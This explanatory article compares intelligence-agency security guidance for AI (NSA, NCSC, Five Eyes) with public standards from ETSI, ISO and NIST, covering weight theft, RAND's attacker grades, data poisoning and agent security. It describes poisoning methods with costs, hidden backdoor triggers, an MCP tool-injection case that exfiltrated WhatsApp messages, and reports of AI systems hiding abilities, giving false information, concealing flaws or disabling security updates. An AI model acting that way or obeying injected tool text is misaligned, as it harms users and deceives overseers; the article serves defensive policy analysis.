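# Intelligence-agency security guidance for AI systems and the limits of public consensus standards

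## The agencies, the standards bodies and the grades of attacker

Intelligence-agency security guidance for AI systems is advice from signals-intelligence and cyber-security agencies on protecting AI models, and the computers that train and run them, from theft and tampering. Signals intelligence means collecting information from other people's communications and electronic systems. The two main publishers are the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Their advice is public and mostly voluntary. Companies, governments and researchers also negotiate public standards in organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

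The agencies also know things they do not publish about their own tradecraft (the methods, tools and habits an intelligence service uses to get into a target and stay there unnoticed) and that of the rival services they watch. Companies that build advanced AI may need protection against those rivals, but nobody can share secret material with a standards committee that works in the open. People who work on AI security disagree about where the requirements for the most advanced systems should come from, in large part because these committees cannot see everything the agencies know.

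### Agencies that both attack and defend

The NSA is part of the US defence department. In *Mission & Combat Support*, the agency describes its field as cryptology, covering both foreign signals intelligence and cyber-security. It adds that it "enables computer network operations", an official term that includes breaking into foreign computers. The NSA has long paired intelligence with security, and an archived version of its mission page listed collecting foreign signals alongside keeping foreign adversaries away from sensitive American information.

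Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's offensive hacking unit, was founded in 1997 and breaks into the hardest digital targets in the world, according to Infobae's *La Agencia de Seguridad Nacional de Estados Unidos inicia una histórica reestructuración* (2026). The NSA dropped the name in 2016 and spread the unit's members around the agency, but General Joshua Rudd, the director since March 2026, has put the unit back together. The NSA also runs and protects the encryption that keeps foreign services out of sensitive US government networks.

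Britain has a similar arrangement under different labels. The NCSC, set up in 2016, describes itself as part of GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, and as the country's National Technical Authority for cyber security. It advises government, businesses and the public. The NCSC does not carry out offensive work, but its parent agency does, through the National Cyber Force, a separate organisation that also draws on the Secret Intelligence Service, the Ministry of Defence and the ministry's science laboratory. Little of that work reaches the public. *The National Cyber Force* (Steed, 2021) could point to only one offensive campaign that Britain had acknowledged, GCHQ's disruption of Islamic State propaganda. GCHQ's then director later co-signed a public account of the National Cyber Force and its missions, which range from supporting military operations to countering serious crime.

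The United States and the United Kingdom belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In each of those three countries, too, the national cyber-security centre is part of the signals-intelligence agency. The five often publish advice together, usually called joint guidance. American joint guidance also tends to carry the signatures of the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency that helps protect government networks and critical infrastructure.

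### The NSA's centre for AI security

In September 2023 General Paul Nakasone, the NSA's outgoing director, announced a new AI Security Center, the Associated Press (2023) reported in *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia*. According to a news account quoted in the security writer Bruce Schneier's *NSA AI Security Center*, the agency set it up because an NSA study had identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge. Nakasone wanted the center to be the place where the agency turned foreign intelligence into best practices and evaluation methods. His successor, General Timothy Haugh, told a conference in 2024 that the work involved both protecting intellectual property and defending models so that people use them properly, the U.S. Air Force reported.

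The first guidance led by the centre, published in April 2024, covers how to deploy AI systems that someone else has built. The NSA (2024) listed CISA, the FBI and the cyber-security centres of the other four countries as partners. The guidance is for owners of national security systems (government networks that carry classified information or support military and intelligence work) and for the "defense industrial base", the companies that supply the armed forces. The NSA added that anyone bringing AI into a high-threat setting could use it. A commercial AI laboratory may fall into neither of the first two groups, however valuable its models are.

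The AI Security Center has appeared in official documents since autumn 2026 as the Super Intelligence Security Center, with the same job. The name changed because President Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The Hindustan Times printed the order in full in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The order keeps the existing legal definition of AI for the new term, at least for now, and does not require changes to older regulations or contracts. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page defines the field as "protecting SI systems from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing" and promises "Intel-Driven" work with industry and universities.

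The centre's place in the NSA is not fully settled. It is part of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the agency's main point of contact with private companies. In September 2026, Rudd began to rebuild the whole agency around five "mission centers", including one for AI and another for cyber-security. Matishak (2026) found in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that the future of the Collaboration Center was still unclear.

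### How a public standard comes about

A consensus standard is a document that a standards body approves under rules that require open participation and general agreement. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define consensus as agreement in which no important interest maintains its opposition on a point of substance, after an effort to consider all views and reconcile them, so the agreement need not be unanimous.

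ISO and IEC write their computing standards through a joint committee, which has subcommittees for AI and for information security. Its members are countries, each represented by its national standards body, and China's takes part on the same terms as America's. The national bodies first vote on a proposal. Experts they nominate, many of them company employees, then write a working draft. The national bodies comment on it, the experts respond and revise it, and a full draft eventually goes to all the national members for a vote. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. If the comments still call for technical changes, a final draft and another vote follow.

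ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, admits organisations directly as members, so a chip maker, a ministry and a university may sit on the same committee. A technical committee, such as ETSI's committee for securing AI, can draft and approve a technical specification on its own. A full European Standard must also go through a public enquiry and a weighted vote of national standards bodies.

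The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency in the Department of Commerce, works differently, though people often call its publications standards too. Its staff post a draft, invite comments from anyone until a deadline, then revise and publish the text. Nobody votes, and the staff decide which comments to accept. Sometimes the feedback comes from a smaller group. According to ExecutiveGov, members of a task group in a NIST consortium gave feedback on ten voluntary practices that NIST, CISA and the NSA's centre issued in autumn 2026 for incidents in which AI agents evade their operators' controls.

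The difference matters when the reason for a protective measure is secret. Someone who wants the measure in an ISO or ETSI text has to persuade outsiders and will usually need to give them a reason, whereas at NIST they formally need to persuade only the staff.

### Who has to obey

Guidance is not binding by itself, so a company may follow all, some or none of the NCSC's advice. Consensus standards are also voluntary, but a company that claims to meet one, or pays an auditor to certify that it does, has committed itself to the standard's requirements, and customers may refuse to buy without the certificate.

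A law binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it, and a regulator or a court enforces it. Laws often borrow from standards. Congress has made certain NIST standards compulsory for federal agencies, and under the European Union's AI Act a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the matching legal duty. A contract binds only those who sign it, but it can set more detailed technical requirements than most laws do. The US defence department, for example, writes a NIST list of security requirements into its agreements with suppliers, which makes the list compulsory for them, though it is only advice for companies without such an agreement. A 2022 presidential memorandum also lets the NSA's director issue binding directives for national security systems, but this power does not cover a private AI company's own data centre.

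### Secrets, and who may hear them

Governments classify information when its release would harm national security. The United States has three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, based on how serious the harm would be. Seeing such material requires a security clearance, which the government grants after investigating a person's background, finances and foreign ties. Even with a clearance, a person may see only the information their current work requires, a rule known as need-to-know. Agencies put the most sensitive material into separate compartments, each with its own list of people allowed access. These compartments are separated physically as well as legally. When a problem with software updates cut NSA staff off from a classified network in November 2026, many of the agency's other networks were unaffected, partly because they were so heavily separated from one another, according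 to a source cited in CNN's *NSA outage hits key facility for Middle East intel operations* (2026). Agencies often keep a fact secret mainly to protect how they learned it. If an agency warns that a foreign service exploits a certain flaw, that service may realize that someone is reading its files.

### What a state wants with an AI model

A current AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called model weights. Training adjusts them until the system performs well, and whoever copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the research organisation RAND in 2024, explains why they are such a good target. The weights are the product of data, research and computing power, and by one estimate the computing power for Google's Gemini Ultra alone cost nearly $200 million. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge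 of its architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, which he may be able to infer from the weights. He can then use the model without monitoring or any of the maker's restrictions. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had already leaked for good.

An attacker can imitate a model without stealing its weights by asking it many questions through its public interface and training a second model on the answers, a technique known as distillation. Attackers can also steal the techniques and design ideas behind new models, which RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* examines. These are harder to guard than weights because they are scattered across code, documents and people's heads, and some can be explained in a short conversation. The weights of a leading model run to terabytes, so a defender can at least watch for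 a large outgoing transfer.

A state might sabotage a rival's model rather than steal it, by corrupting the training data or planting a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave on command. The incentive to do this grows as armies and ministries come to depend on AI systems. RAND left sabotage out of its study of weights, but the NSA's definition covers it, since a poisoned model has learned the wrong thing. American policy is most explicit about theft. A June 2026 order made it policy to protect American ingenuity and intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries" (White House, 2026).

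### Five grades of attacker, five levels of protection

Protecting against a foreign intelligence service costs far more than protecting against a student, so RAND sorted attacks into five grades of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and matched each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, meant to stop attackers of that grade. Each grade describes a single operation, with the people, time and money behind it, so the same intelligence service can appear in two grades, depending on how badly it wants the target.

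| Grade | Typical attacker | Rough size of the operation | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with general computer skills, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One person with security skills, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | SL3 |
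| OC4 | Leading state services on ordinary operations | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | The most capable state services on their top priorities | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

Each grade includes the abilities of those below it. RAND treats the boundaries between grades as marks on a continuous scale, so a real attacker may well fall between two grades.

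The attackers in the last row differ from the others in expertise as well as money. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a public attempt to turn the top level into requirements, describes them as having "expertise years ahead of the public state of the art". Read literally, this means an SL5 defence must stop some attacks that its designers could not look up. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed similarly mentioned that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

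Suppose an NSA team has found a flaw, unnoticed by the manufacturer, in a component used in most large data centres. The agency exploits the flaw against foreign targets and suspects that a rival service has found it too. An American AI company keeps its weights on machines that contain the component. If the agency publishes the flaw, the manufacturer will fix it, the foreign targets will install the fix, and the rival will learn what the Americans know. If the agency keeps the flaw secret, the company will go on meeting every public standard while remaining vulnerable. What can the agency require of the company without revealing the flaw, and on what grounds should anyone without a clearance accept the requirement?

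## What the agencies' public guidance asks for

The agencies' main joint guidance on AI began with *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK NCSC published with CISA in November 2023. Another 21 agencies signed it, including the NSA, the FBI and the cyber-security authorities of France, Germany, Israel and Japan. The signatories came from 18 countries, not including China. Seventeen companies, universities and research organisations contributed to the text, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, which have some of the most valuable models to protect.

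The guidelines and the agencies' later documents on deployment and on data are all marked TLP:CLEAR, which lets anyone share them without restriction. A foreign intelligence service can read all three as soon as an American company can, and the agencies presumably write with both readers in mind.

### Advice for every kind of AI system

The NCSC wrote mainly for "providers", meaning anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under their own name. It especially had in mind providers that build on a hosted model or reach one through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets one program use another. A bank that adds a chatbot to its website fits this description better than the laboratory that trained the chatbot's model. CISA (2023) said the guidelines apply to all types of AI systems, "not just frontier models", as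 the most advanced models are commonly called. Claire W addressed the NCSC's announcement, *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, to small, medium-sized and large organisations, the public sector and security professionals.

The guidance covers four phases of an AI system's life: design, development, deployment and operation. During design, the provider should work out who might attack the system and what would happen if part of it failed (threat modelling), and consider security when choosing a model. During development, it should check its suppliers, keep track of its models, data and prompts, and record where the training data came from. During deployment, it should protect the infrastructure, plan for incidents and test the model for weaknesses before release. Once the system is running, the provider should monitor inputs and outputs, distribute updates safely and share what it learns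 with others.

Most of this guidance would apply to any software, and the NCSC acknowledges that it stayed close to existing practice, including its own advice to software developers and a NIST framework for secure software. The agencies also cover some attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read.

The public guidance covers theft of weights only briefly. The NCSC distinguishes direct access to a model, in which the attacker acquires the weights, from indirect access, in which the attacker sends it queries and studies the answers. It recommends controls that detect and block suspicious queries to counter indirect access, and "standard cyber security best practices" to counter direct access. That may be enough for a bank that runs a chatbot, but a laboratory that expects a foreign intelligence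 service to try to steal its weights learns little from it, because such a service will have prepared for standard practices.

The agencies are more precise about tampering. They ask developers to compute a cryptographic hash of the model's weights as soon as training ends. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, so users can check that they have the model the developer released. The check does not detect poisoning during training, because the developer would have hashed the poisoned model.

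The guidelines do not mention state attackers, and the agencies do not grade attackers. The agencies note that an attack's sophistication and methods depend on the adversary, and they leave each organisation to compare the advice with its own "threat profile". Public standards later developed from these guidelines, and in April 2024 the NSA's new AI Security Center gave more detailed guidance on how to run an AI system safely.

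### Protecting a model that someone else built

The NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) expands on the last two phases of the 2023 guidelines, deployment and operation. The center and its six partners wrote it for organisations that run somebody else's AI system on their own premises or in a private cloud, especially those in "high-threat, high-value environments". It does not cover organisations that only use a system running on another company's computers. The agencies refer readers to the 2023 guidelines for design and development.

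The agencies' most detailed advice on guarding weights is therefore for organisations that did not train the model, and these often have less to lose. Many of them run open-weight models, which anyone can download, so a thief gains nothing by stealing the weights unless the organisation has trained them further on its own data. The developers of the leading closed models mostly keep control of their weights, and the agencies had written only the more general text for them. Laboratories can adopt the 2024 measures too, and the agencies plainly understood the value of weights, since they call them "the essence of the AI system".

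The measures cover three areas: the computers and networks around the model, the model itself, and the day-to-day running of the system. The agencies link many of the measures to the Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a minimum set of practices that CISA and NIST recommend to every organisation in the United States, and cite fifteen of these goals in brackets. CISA and NIST chose the goals to counter the most common and most damaging threats. An organisation could meet all fifteen without being ready for a rarer threat, a state intelligence service that spends a year targeting one company.

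The table below sorts the main measures by the kind of attacker that would justify them. The agencies list the measures together, so this sorting is a judgement.

| Part of the guidance | Ordinary good practice | Measures that make sense mainly against a state |
|---|---|---|
| The deployment environment | Install security updates; require multifactor login that resists phishing; restrict network traffic with firewalls; monitor the network; encrypt data in transit | Require two people for access to the weights; keep encryption keys in a hardware security module |
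| The AI system | Verify files with hashes and signatures; control versions; inspect imported models before use; check inputs; log inputs, outputs and errors | Store the weights in a vault, a highly restricted zone or a hardware security module; switch off unneeded hardware communication; protect against emanations and side channels |
| Operation and maintenance | Limit access by role; train staff; hire outside testers; test each new version; keep backups that nobody can alter | None |

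Some entries in the right-hand column have other uses. Banks keep keys in hardware security modules, and a two-person rule also stops a single dishonest employee. But a company worried only about criminals would rarely pay for the whole column, since very few criminals try to read a computer's stray radio signals.

### How much the agencies explain

An ordinary security team would know how to act on most of the left-hand column. The agencies name the kind of login they want, refer to a checklist for cloud services and recommend a format for hardware makers to announce security flaws. The items in the right-hand column take up only a few sentences of an eleven-page document.

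The agencies ask for "two-person control" and "two-person integrity" over access to the weights. Two-person control means that a second authorised person watches a sensitive operation and can tell if something is wrong, and two-person integrity means that nobody is ever alone with the protected item. The agencies mention both terms in a single sentence, as an example of how to close a gap in an organisation's defences, and do not explain which operations need the second person.

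How practical the two-person rule is depends on which actions it covers. If an engineer needs a colleague's approval to copy the weights out of storage, the rule is easy to follow. If two people have to approve every occasion on which a server loads the weights, a company that runs its model on thousands of machines cannot follow it. The second person must also understand enough to notice an unusual request, or the approval becomes a formality. The agencies cite one of the Cybersecurity Performance Goals beside this measure, but that goal is about keeping administrators' accounts separate from ordinary ones, and an organisation can meet it without requiring a second person.

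Hardware security modules are tamper-resistant devices that hold encryption keys and perform the encryption internally, so that the key never leaves the device. The agencies list them both as a place for keys and as one of three options for storing the weights. The modules are much better suited to keys, which are tiny, than to a leading model's terabytes of weights, so in practice a company would keep the encrypted weights elsewhere and only the key in the module. But before the model can answer a question, the company's machines have to decrypt the weights and load them into their processors' memory. The agencies recommend encryption for stored weights and for data in transit, but not for weights loaded in memory. An attacker who controls one of those machines could copy the weights from its memory without the key.

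A highly restricted zone is a separate part of the network with very few connections to the rest. For details, the agencies refer readers to a 2021 Canadian publication on network zones.

The agencies give no such reference for emanations. Electronic equipment gives off faint radio waves, and its power consumption and timing vary with the data it is handling. Someone who measures these leaks, in some cases from outside the room, may be able to reconstruct part of the data. Leaks through timing or power use are examples of side channels. The agencies' only advice on these leaks is to "protect against emanation or side channel techniques". They do not discuss how much shielding a data centre needs, which signals matter most, how close an attacker would have to come or how to test whether the protection works. They also list none of the Cybersecurity Performance Goals beside this advice.

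The line is also only an example under a broader recommendation to protect the hardware that stores the weights "as feasible", a qualifier that leaves the decision to the reader. Shielding is expensive, and a company could reasonably decide against it, because the agencies do not indicate whether anyone has tried such an attack on AI hardware or how likely one is. A reader without a clearance cannot tell whether the line is based on something an intelligence service has seen, which would be a good reason to spend the money, or on a habit carried over from protecting classified computers, which would be a much weaker one.

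The agencies qualify other recommendations in similar ways. They prefer finer-grained access control "where feasible", and they recommend scanners for malicious code in AI models "if and when available". These qualifiers are sensible in advice for thousands of different organisations, some of which lack the budget for such measures. But they make the advice hard to use as a requirement, since an auditor could hardly fail a company for omitting something it judged infeasible.

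The agencies advise ongoing "compromise assessments", or searches for signs of an intruder who is already inside, on every device that people use for privileged access or critical services. This measure appears only in the conclusion, at the top of a list of particularly important ones. Of everything in the document, it perhaps best fits how state intelligence services operate, because they want to stay in a target unnoticed. But the agencies don't say what signs a security team should look for to recognise a careful intruder. An intelligence agency might know such signs and be reluctant to publish them.

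The guidance does not openly draw on secret reporting. All 19 entries in its bibliography are public, and they include work by NIST, Google and university researchers. The agencies mention actors who have "historically used data theft" to advance their interests, which may well describe states, and warn that advanced attackers combine several methods. They do not name a state attacker, sort attackers into grades or define a high-threat environment. A company that carried out every measure would still not know whether it had reached something like RAND's second security level or its fourth.

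### Poisoned data and bought-in components

Sabotage gets more attention in the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the AI Security Center wrote with CISA, the FBI and the Australian, New Zealand and British centres. It is for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including owners of national security systems, the defence industry, civilian federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The agencies set out ten steps for protecting the data that train and run a model. To know where data came from and whether anyone has changed them, organisations should use reliable sources and log the data's path, verify files with hashes, and have everyone who revises a dataset sign the change digitally. The next four steps are to use trusted computing infrastructure, restrict access according to the data's sensitivity, encrypt the data and store them on certified devices. The last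 three are privacy-preserving techniques, secure deletion and regular risk reviews.

The advice is more precise here than in 2024, and much of the detail comes from NIST's public technical documents. The agencies cite a NIST standard for encryption hardware in storage devices, NIST's guidelines for encrypting connections, and its instructions for erasing old drives. They also go beyond the 2024 text by recommending that organisations keep data encrypted during processing and process it in secure enclaves, which are isolated areas that the rest of the computer cannot read. They present this as a way to protect data, but it would also help protect model weights in use.

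Most of the document is about three risks: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift. The best-explained attack is split-view poisoning. Some very large training datasets are lists of web addresses from which users download the data themselves. Over time some of the domains expire. An attacker can buy them and put up different content, which everyone who uses the list from then on will download. The NSA reports that buying enough domains for an effective attack often costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 for one image dataset. The remedy is also cheap. The list's compiler adds a hash for each item, and users discard any download that doesn't match.

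Another attack exploits the fact that Wikipedia makes downloadable copies of its pages twice a month at known times. An attacker who edits pages shortly beforehand can get false material into the copy before volunteers remove it, and industry researchers estimated that this could affect up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia. The agencies suggest copying pages in a random order or freezing edits until someone has reviewed them. They admit that this works less well against subtle changes that look correct to a human reviewer but affect what the model learns.

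That admission matters more for a state attacker than for the others. The third risk, data drift, happens without an attack, when the data a system receives in use gradually become different from the data it learned from and its accuracy declines. To help operators tell drift from poisoning, the agencies suggest that slow change is more likely to be drift and sudden change more likely to be an attack. This rule is reasonable against attackers in a hurry, but a patient intelligence service could make its changes slowly. It could also plant a hidden trigger that doesn't affect the model's ordinary performance, which an operator watching for a drop in accuracy would not detect.

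The agencies refer to "malicious actors" throughout their discussion of these risks and do not name a state. The closest they come to grading attackers is a warning that the $60 attack is within reach of "low-resource threat actors". They also acknowledge that filtering bad material out of the data for a large general-purpose model is still a research problem, and they consider it impractical for now to prescribe exact methods.

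The Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC), part of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), published guidance on the whole AI supply chain in October 2025. Agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States joined a revised version in March 2026 (ASD's ACSC, 2026). The NSA signed for the United States and the National Intelligence Service for South Korea. The guidance is for organisations that develop AI or build it into their own systems. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) lists five things that these organisations often obtain from outside: data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. The March revision added advice to quarantine and test AI data before full use, according to MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines*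 (2026).

Hardware is the part of the supply chain where a capable intelligence service could hide something that no software scan would find, but it gets only about one page in the guidance, compared with three each for data and models. ASD's ACSC (2025) left organisations to prioritise the measures according to their own assessment of the risks, and referred their security staff elsewhere for technical detail. The agency matched the guidance to two public catalogues that describe the attacks, one from NIST and one from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government.

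### Agents and the tools they use

An AI agent is a system in which a model plans and carries out a task largely by itself, using other software. Six agencies from the Five Eyes countries wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) for governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry. NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April. The agencies sort the risks into five groups (privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structural, and accountability) and illustrate each with an invented case.

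To illustrate privilege risks, the agencies describe a hypothetical company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed each action. Design and configuration risks include systems that check permissions only at start-up and keep relying on the result. Behaviour risks arise when an agent does something its owner did not intend. For example, an agent told to keep a server running as long as possible might turn off security updates because they require a restart. Structural risks come from the connections among agents and tools, through which one error or compromised component can affect the rest. Accountability risks arise when several agents have each contributed a step and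 nobody can work out which one caused the damage.

The agencies' advice on agents is more specific than their advice on weights. They want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity, the fewest possible permissions, and credentials that expire when the job is done. They also say that people, rather than the agent, should decide in advance which actions need human approval, and that agents should not be able to write to the logs that record their behaviour.

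The agencies' firmest recommendation is that organisations never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and that they use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Unlike the line on emanations, it is not qualified by "as feasible". Organisations can follow it without knowing about any particular attack, so the agencies could recommend it even if some of their reasons were secret. But it is a demanding limit, since the agencies observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and much of the work there is sensitive and not low-risk.

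In this guidance, the agencies describe attackers as malicious actors and, in one example, a malicious insider. They do not mention state attackers or sort attackers into grades. They also warn about the agent itself, a danger that RAND's scale does not cover. They note that some AI systems have given false information or hidden their abilities, and that an agent might conceal a security flaw it has found.

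The agencies again refer readers to public lists for how attackers operate, in this case MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI and a list from OWASP, an open community of software-security specialists. They caution that these lists concentrate on language models and may miss attacks that only agents make possible, and that intelligence about threats to agents "is still evolving". They propose that AI developers and governments compile the missing information together. The agencies may know more than they could print, but it is just as possible that, because the technology is so new, their secret knowledge was not far ahead of published research.

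In May 2026 the NSA published *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), this time without partners. The guidance is for organisations that use MCP in production or wherever the stakes are high. MCP is a set of rules for messages between an AI model and outside tools, one of the connections agents depend on. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and it quickly became the usual way to make such connections. For example, an assistant asked to plan a trip may use MCP to look up flights, visa rules and the local time from separate services.

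The NSA objects that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves too much of its security optional. Developers do not have to check who is connecting. MCP services often accept a token as proof of permission, but the core rules do not specify when a token expires or how to revoke it. Record-keeping is largely up to each developer. A service may also change what it does after a user approves it, and often the user is not asked to approve it again.

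The NSA supports this with cases that researchers have made public. In one, researchers connected an assistant to both a trusted WhatsApp tool and a malicious service. The malicious service had a harmless description when the user installed it. After the second use, the service replaced that description with hidden instructions, and the assistant handed over the user's WhatsApp messages without asking. In another case, a flaw in a program for testing MCP services let attackers run their own commands on the machine. The program's makers had already fixed the flaw, and it was listed in the public register of software flaws.

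The NSA advises organisations to choose MCP projects that are actively maintained, apply their strictest code review to new ones, run the services on their own machines where possible and keep sensitive data separate. Jamison (2026) reports in *NSA Urges Stronger Security Measures for Model Context Protocol Deployments* that the agency also wants developers, researchers and standards organisations to work together on the problem, especially for national-security uses. Secrecy does not prevent this, since anyone on a standards committee could look up the WhatsApp demonstration and judge whether the NSA's criticism of the protocol is fair. The NSA again describes the attackers in its examples as malicious actors without specifying their nationality or skill. It does not need to, because almost anyone could exploit the weaknesses it describes.

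### Guidance that outsiders cannot open

The agencies kept publishing through 2026, with a Five Eyes statement in June, an advisory on distillation in September and the voluntary practices for incidents involving AI agents in October. The NSA's public list of cyber-security guidance now runs to 19 screens. Below the list, the NSA notes that some further guidance is protected and can be opened only with a Common Access Card, the identity card that the US defence department issues to its personnel and some contractors.

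Protected guidance is not necessarily classified, and some of it may have nothing to do with AI. The public advice on two-person control and emanations is brief, but the NSA may have written longer guidance that is protected. An engineer at an AI laboratory without a defence contract would normally lack the card needed to read protected guidance, and so could not check.

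## What consensus standards contain and where they stop

The NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the British ministry in charge of AI policy, built a government code of practice on the NCSC's 2023 guidelines and took the code to ETSI, which made it a European Standard. The text began in a signals-intelligence agency and then went through a public consultation, an open committee and a vote of national standards bodies, so it is a good case for seeing what a consensus process keeps and leaves out.

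### From agency guidelines to a European Standard

DSIT consulted on a draft code between May and August 2024. The NCSC's slide deck, *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, reports 12 workshops and 123 responses, five of them from governments. Eighty per cent of respondents supported the plan and 11 per cent opposed it. They mainly asked for more help applying the code. At least 83 per cent supported each of the 12 draft principles, according to the UK government's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI*. Officials added an implementation guide and a thirteenth principle, on disposing of old models and data. The UK government published the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. It is voluntary and sets the minimum protections expected of every organisation it covers.

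ETSI could move quickly because it started from a finished text. On 23 April 2025 it announced a technical specification, TS 104 223, with 13 principles and 72 more detailed provisions (ETSI, 2025). The full European Standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), followed in December. National standards organisations had voted for it in a three-month approval procedure, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI*. They had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own.

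The NCSC had hoped that a European Standard would align with the EU's AI Act. But when Estonia adopted ETSI's text at the end of 2025, the Estonian catalogue listed no EU directive or regulation linked to it. That suggests companies cannot yet use the standard to claim a legal presumption of compliance with the Act.

The 13 principles follow the four phases of the NCSC's guidelines and add a fifth for the end of a system's life. They cover staff training, human oversight and information for users, as well as the usual threat assessments, supplier checks, testing and monitoring.

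About two-thirds of the 72 provisions are requirements ("shall"), and the rest are recommendations ("should"). Many of the requirements oblige an organisation to have something an auditor can inspect, such as an inventory, an audit trail, a recovery plan or a policy for receiving reports of flaws. Few specify how strong a protection must be. Some of the measures that would help most against a stealthy intruder are only recommendations, so a company can meet every requirement without hiring independent testers or searching its logs for breaches.

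The ETSI standard mentions model weights in a single provision. Where weights could be confidential, developers "shall put proportionate protections in place". The same sentence is in the British code, so the wording did not change through a consultation, a committee and a vote. ETSI does not specify what the protections should be proportionate to.

ETSI lists types of attack but does not mention states or grade attackers by skill. Its examples are data poisoning, model inversion (working out facts about the training data from a model's answers) and membership inference (finding out whether a particular record was in the training data), all of which academic researchers have published on. It tells the organisations that run AI systems to choose controls based on cost and their "corporate risk tolerance". That is reasonable for a company that would bear most of the damage from an attack. But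 if a rival state stole a leading model and used it against the developer's home country, much of the damage would fall on other people, and a company that followed this provision could still spend too little on security.

The NSA recommended two-person control, hardware security modules and protection against emanations in April 2024, a month before the British consultation opened. EN 304 223 includes none of the three and does not cite the NSA's guidance. The standard's purpose explains this better than secrecy does, since anyone could download the NSA's document. The NCSC wanted international agreement on "minimum security requirements", and it attributed the AI industry's support to requirements that were reasonable and proportionate. A firm that runs a customer-service chatbot would have been hard to persuade to have two people oversee every access to a file.

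### ISO's guidance, NIST's overlays and the EU's security goal

On 14 October 2026, ISO/IEC (2026) published ISO/IEC 27090, a document on attacks against AI systems for organisations of all types and sizes that develop or use AI. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, an unofficial summary, reports that the standard covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, including poisoning, model theft and prompt injection. Each gets about a page on how it works, what harm it could do and how to detect and counter it. The standard assumes deliberate, motivated and capable attackers, but the summary criticises it for largely disregarding insiders. This gap matters to a laboratory worried about espionage, because a foreign intelligence service may find it easier to recruit an employee than to break through a firewall.

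NIST plans a series of AI overlays based on SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls for federal agencies. An overlay selects controls from a general catalogue and adds to or tightens them for one kind of system. In January, NIST (2026) circulated an outline of the first overlay, which covers predictive AI and uses the examples of a system that forecasts when machinery will break down and one that screens job applicants. Later volumes are to cover generative AI, agents and AI developers, the last of which is the most relevant to a laboratory.

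The outline assumes that the AI system is "moderate impact" and that the organisation already has the matching baseline controls. Federal agencies grade systems by the harm a breach would do. A breach of a moderate-impact system would have serious effects, and a breach of a high-impact system would have severe or catastrophic ones. A tool for screening job applicants fits the moderate grade well enough, but the theft of a leading model by a hostile state would probably count as high impact. NIST has asked for alternatives to the assumption and intends to revisit it, so the volume for developers may start from a higher level.

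The controls NIST is considering include "Use of All-Source Intelligence", which in SP 800-53 means drawing on every available kind of intelligence when assessing risk. A public catalogue can therefore list the use of intelligence as a control without containing any intelligence, but the control does little for a company that receives none from an agency.

None of this is in force. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (the project's name since 20 October 2026), lists only a concept paper from August 2025 and the January outline. NIST will not require anyone to use the overlays, even when they are final.

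The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, final since July 2025, instead has each provider specify the attackers its protections should stop. This "security goal" must cover insiders, as ASIS International, an association of security professionals, explains. The provider must also check the backgrounds of people who could read or change unreleased weights and arrange regular independent security reviews. These commitments apply only to models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's category for the most capable ones. The code is not a consensus standard. Independent experts wrote it for the European Commission after several rounds of comment, and companies choose whether to sign.

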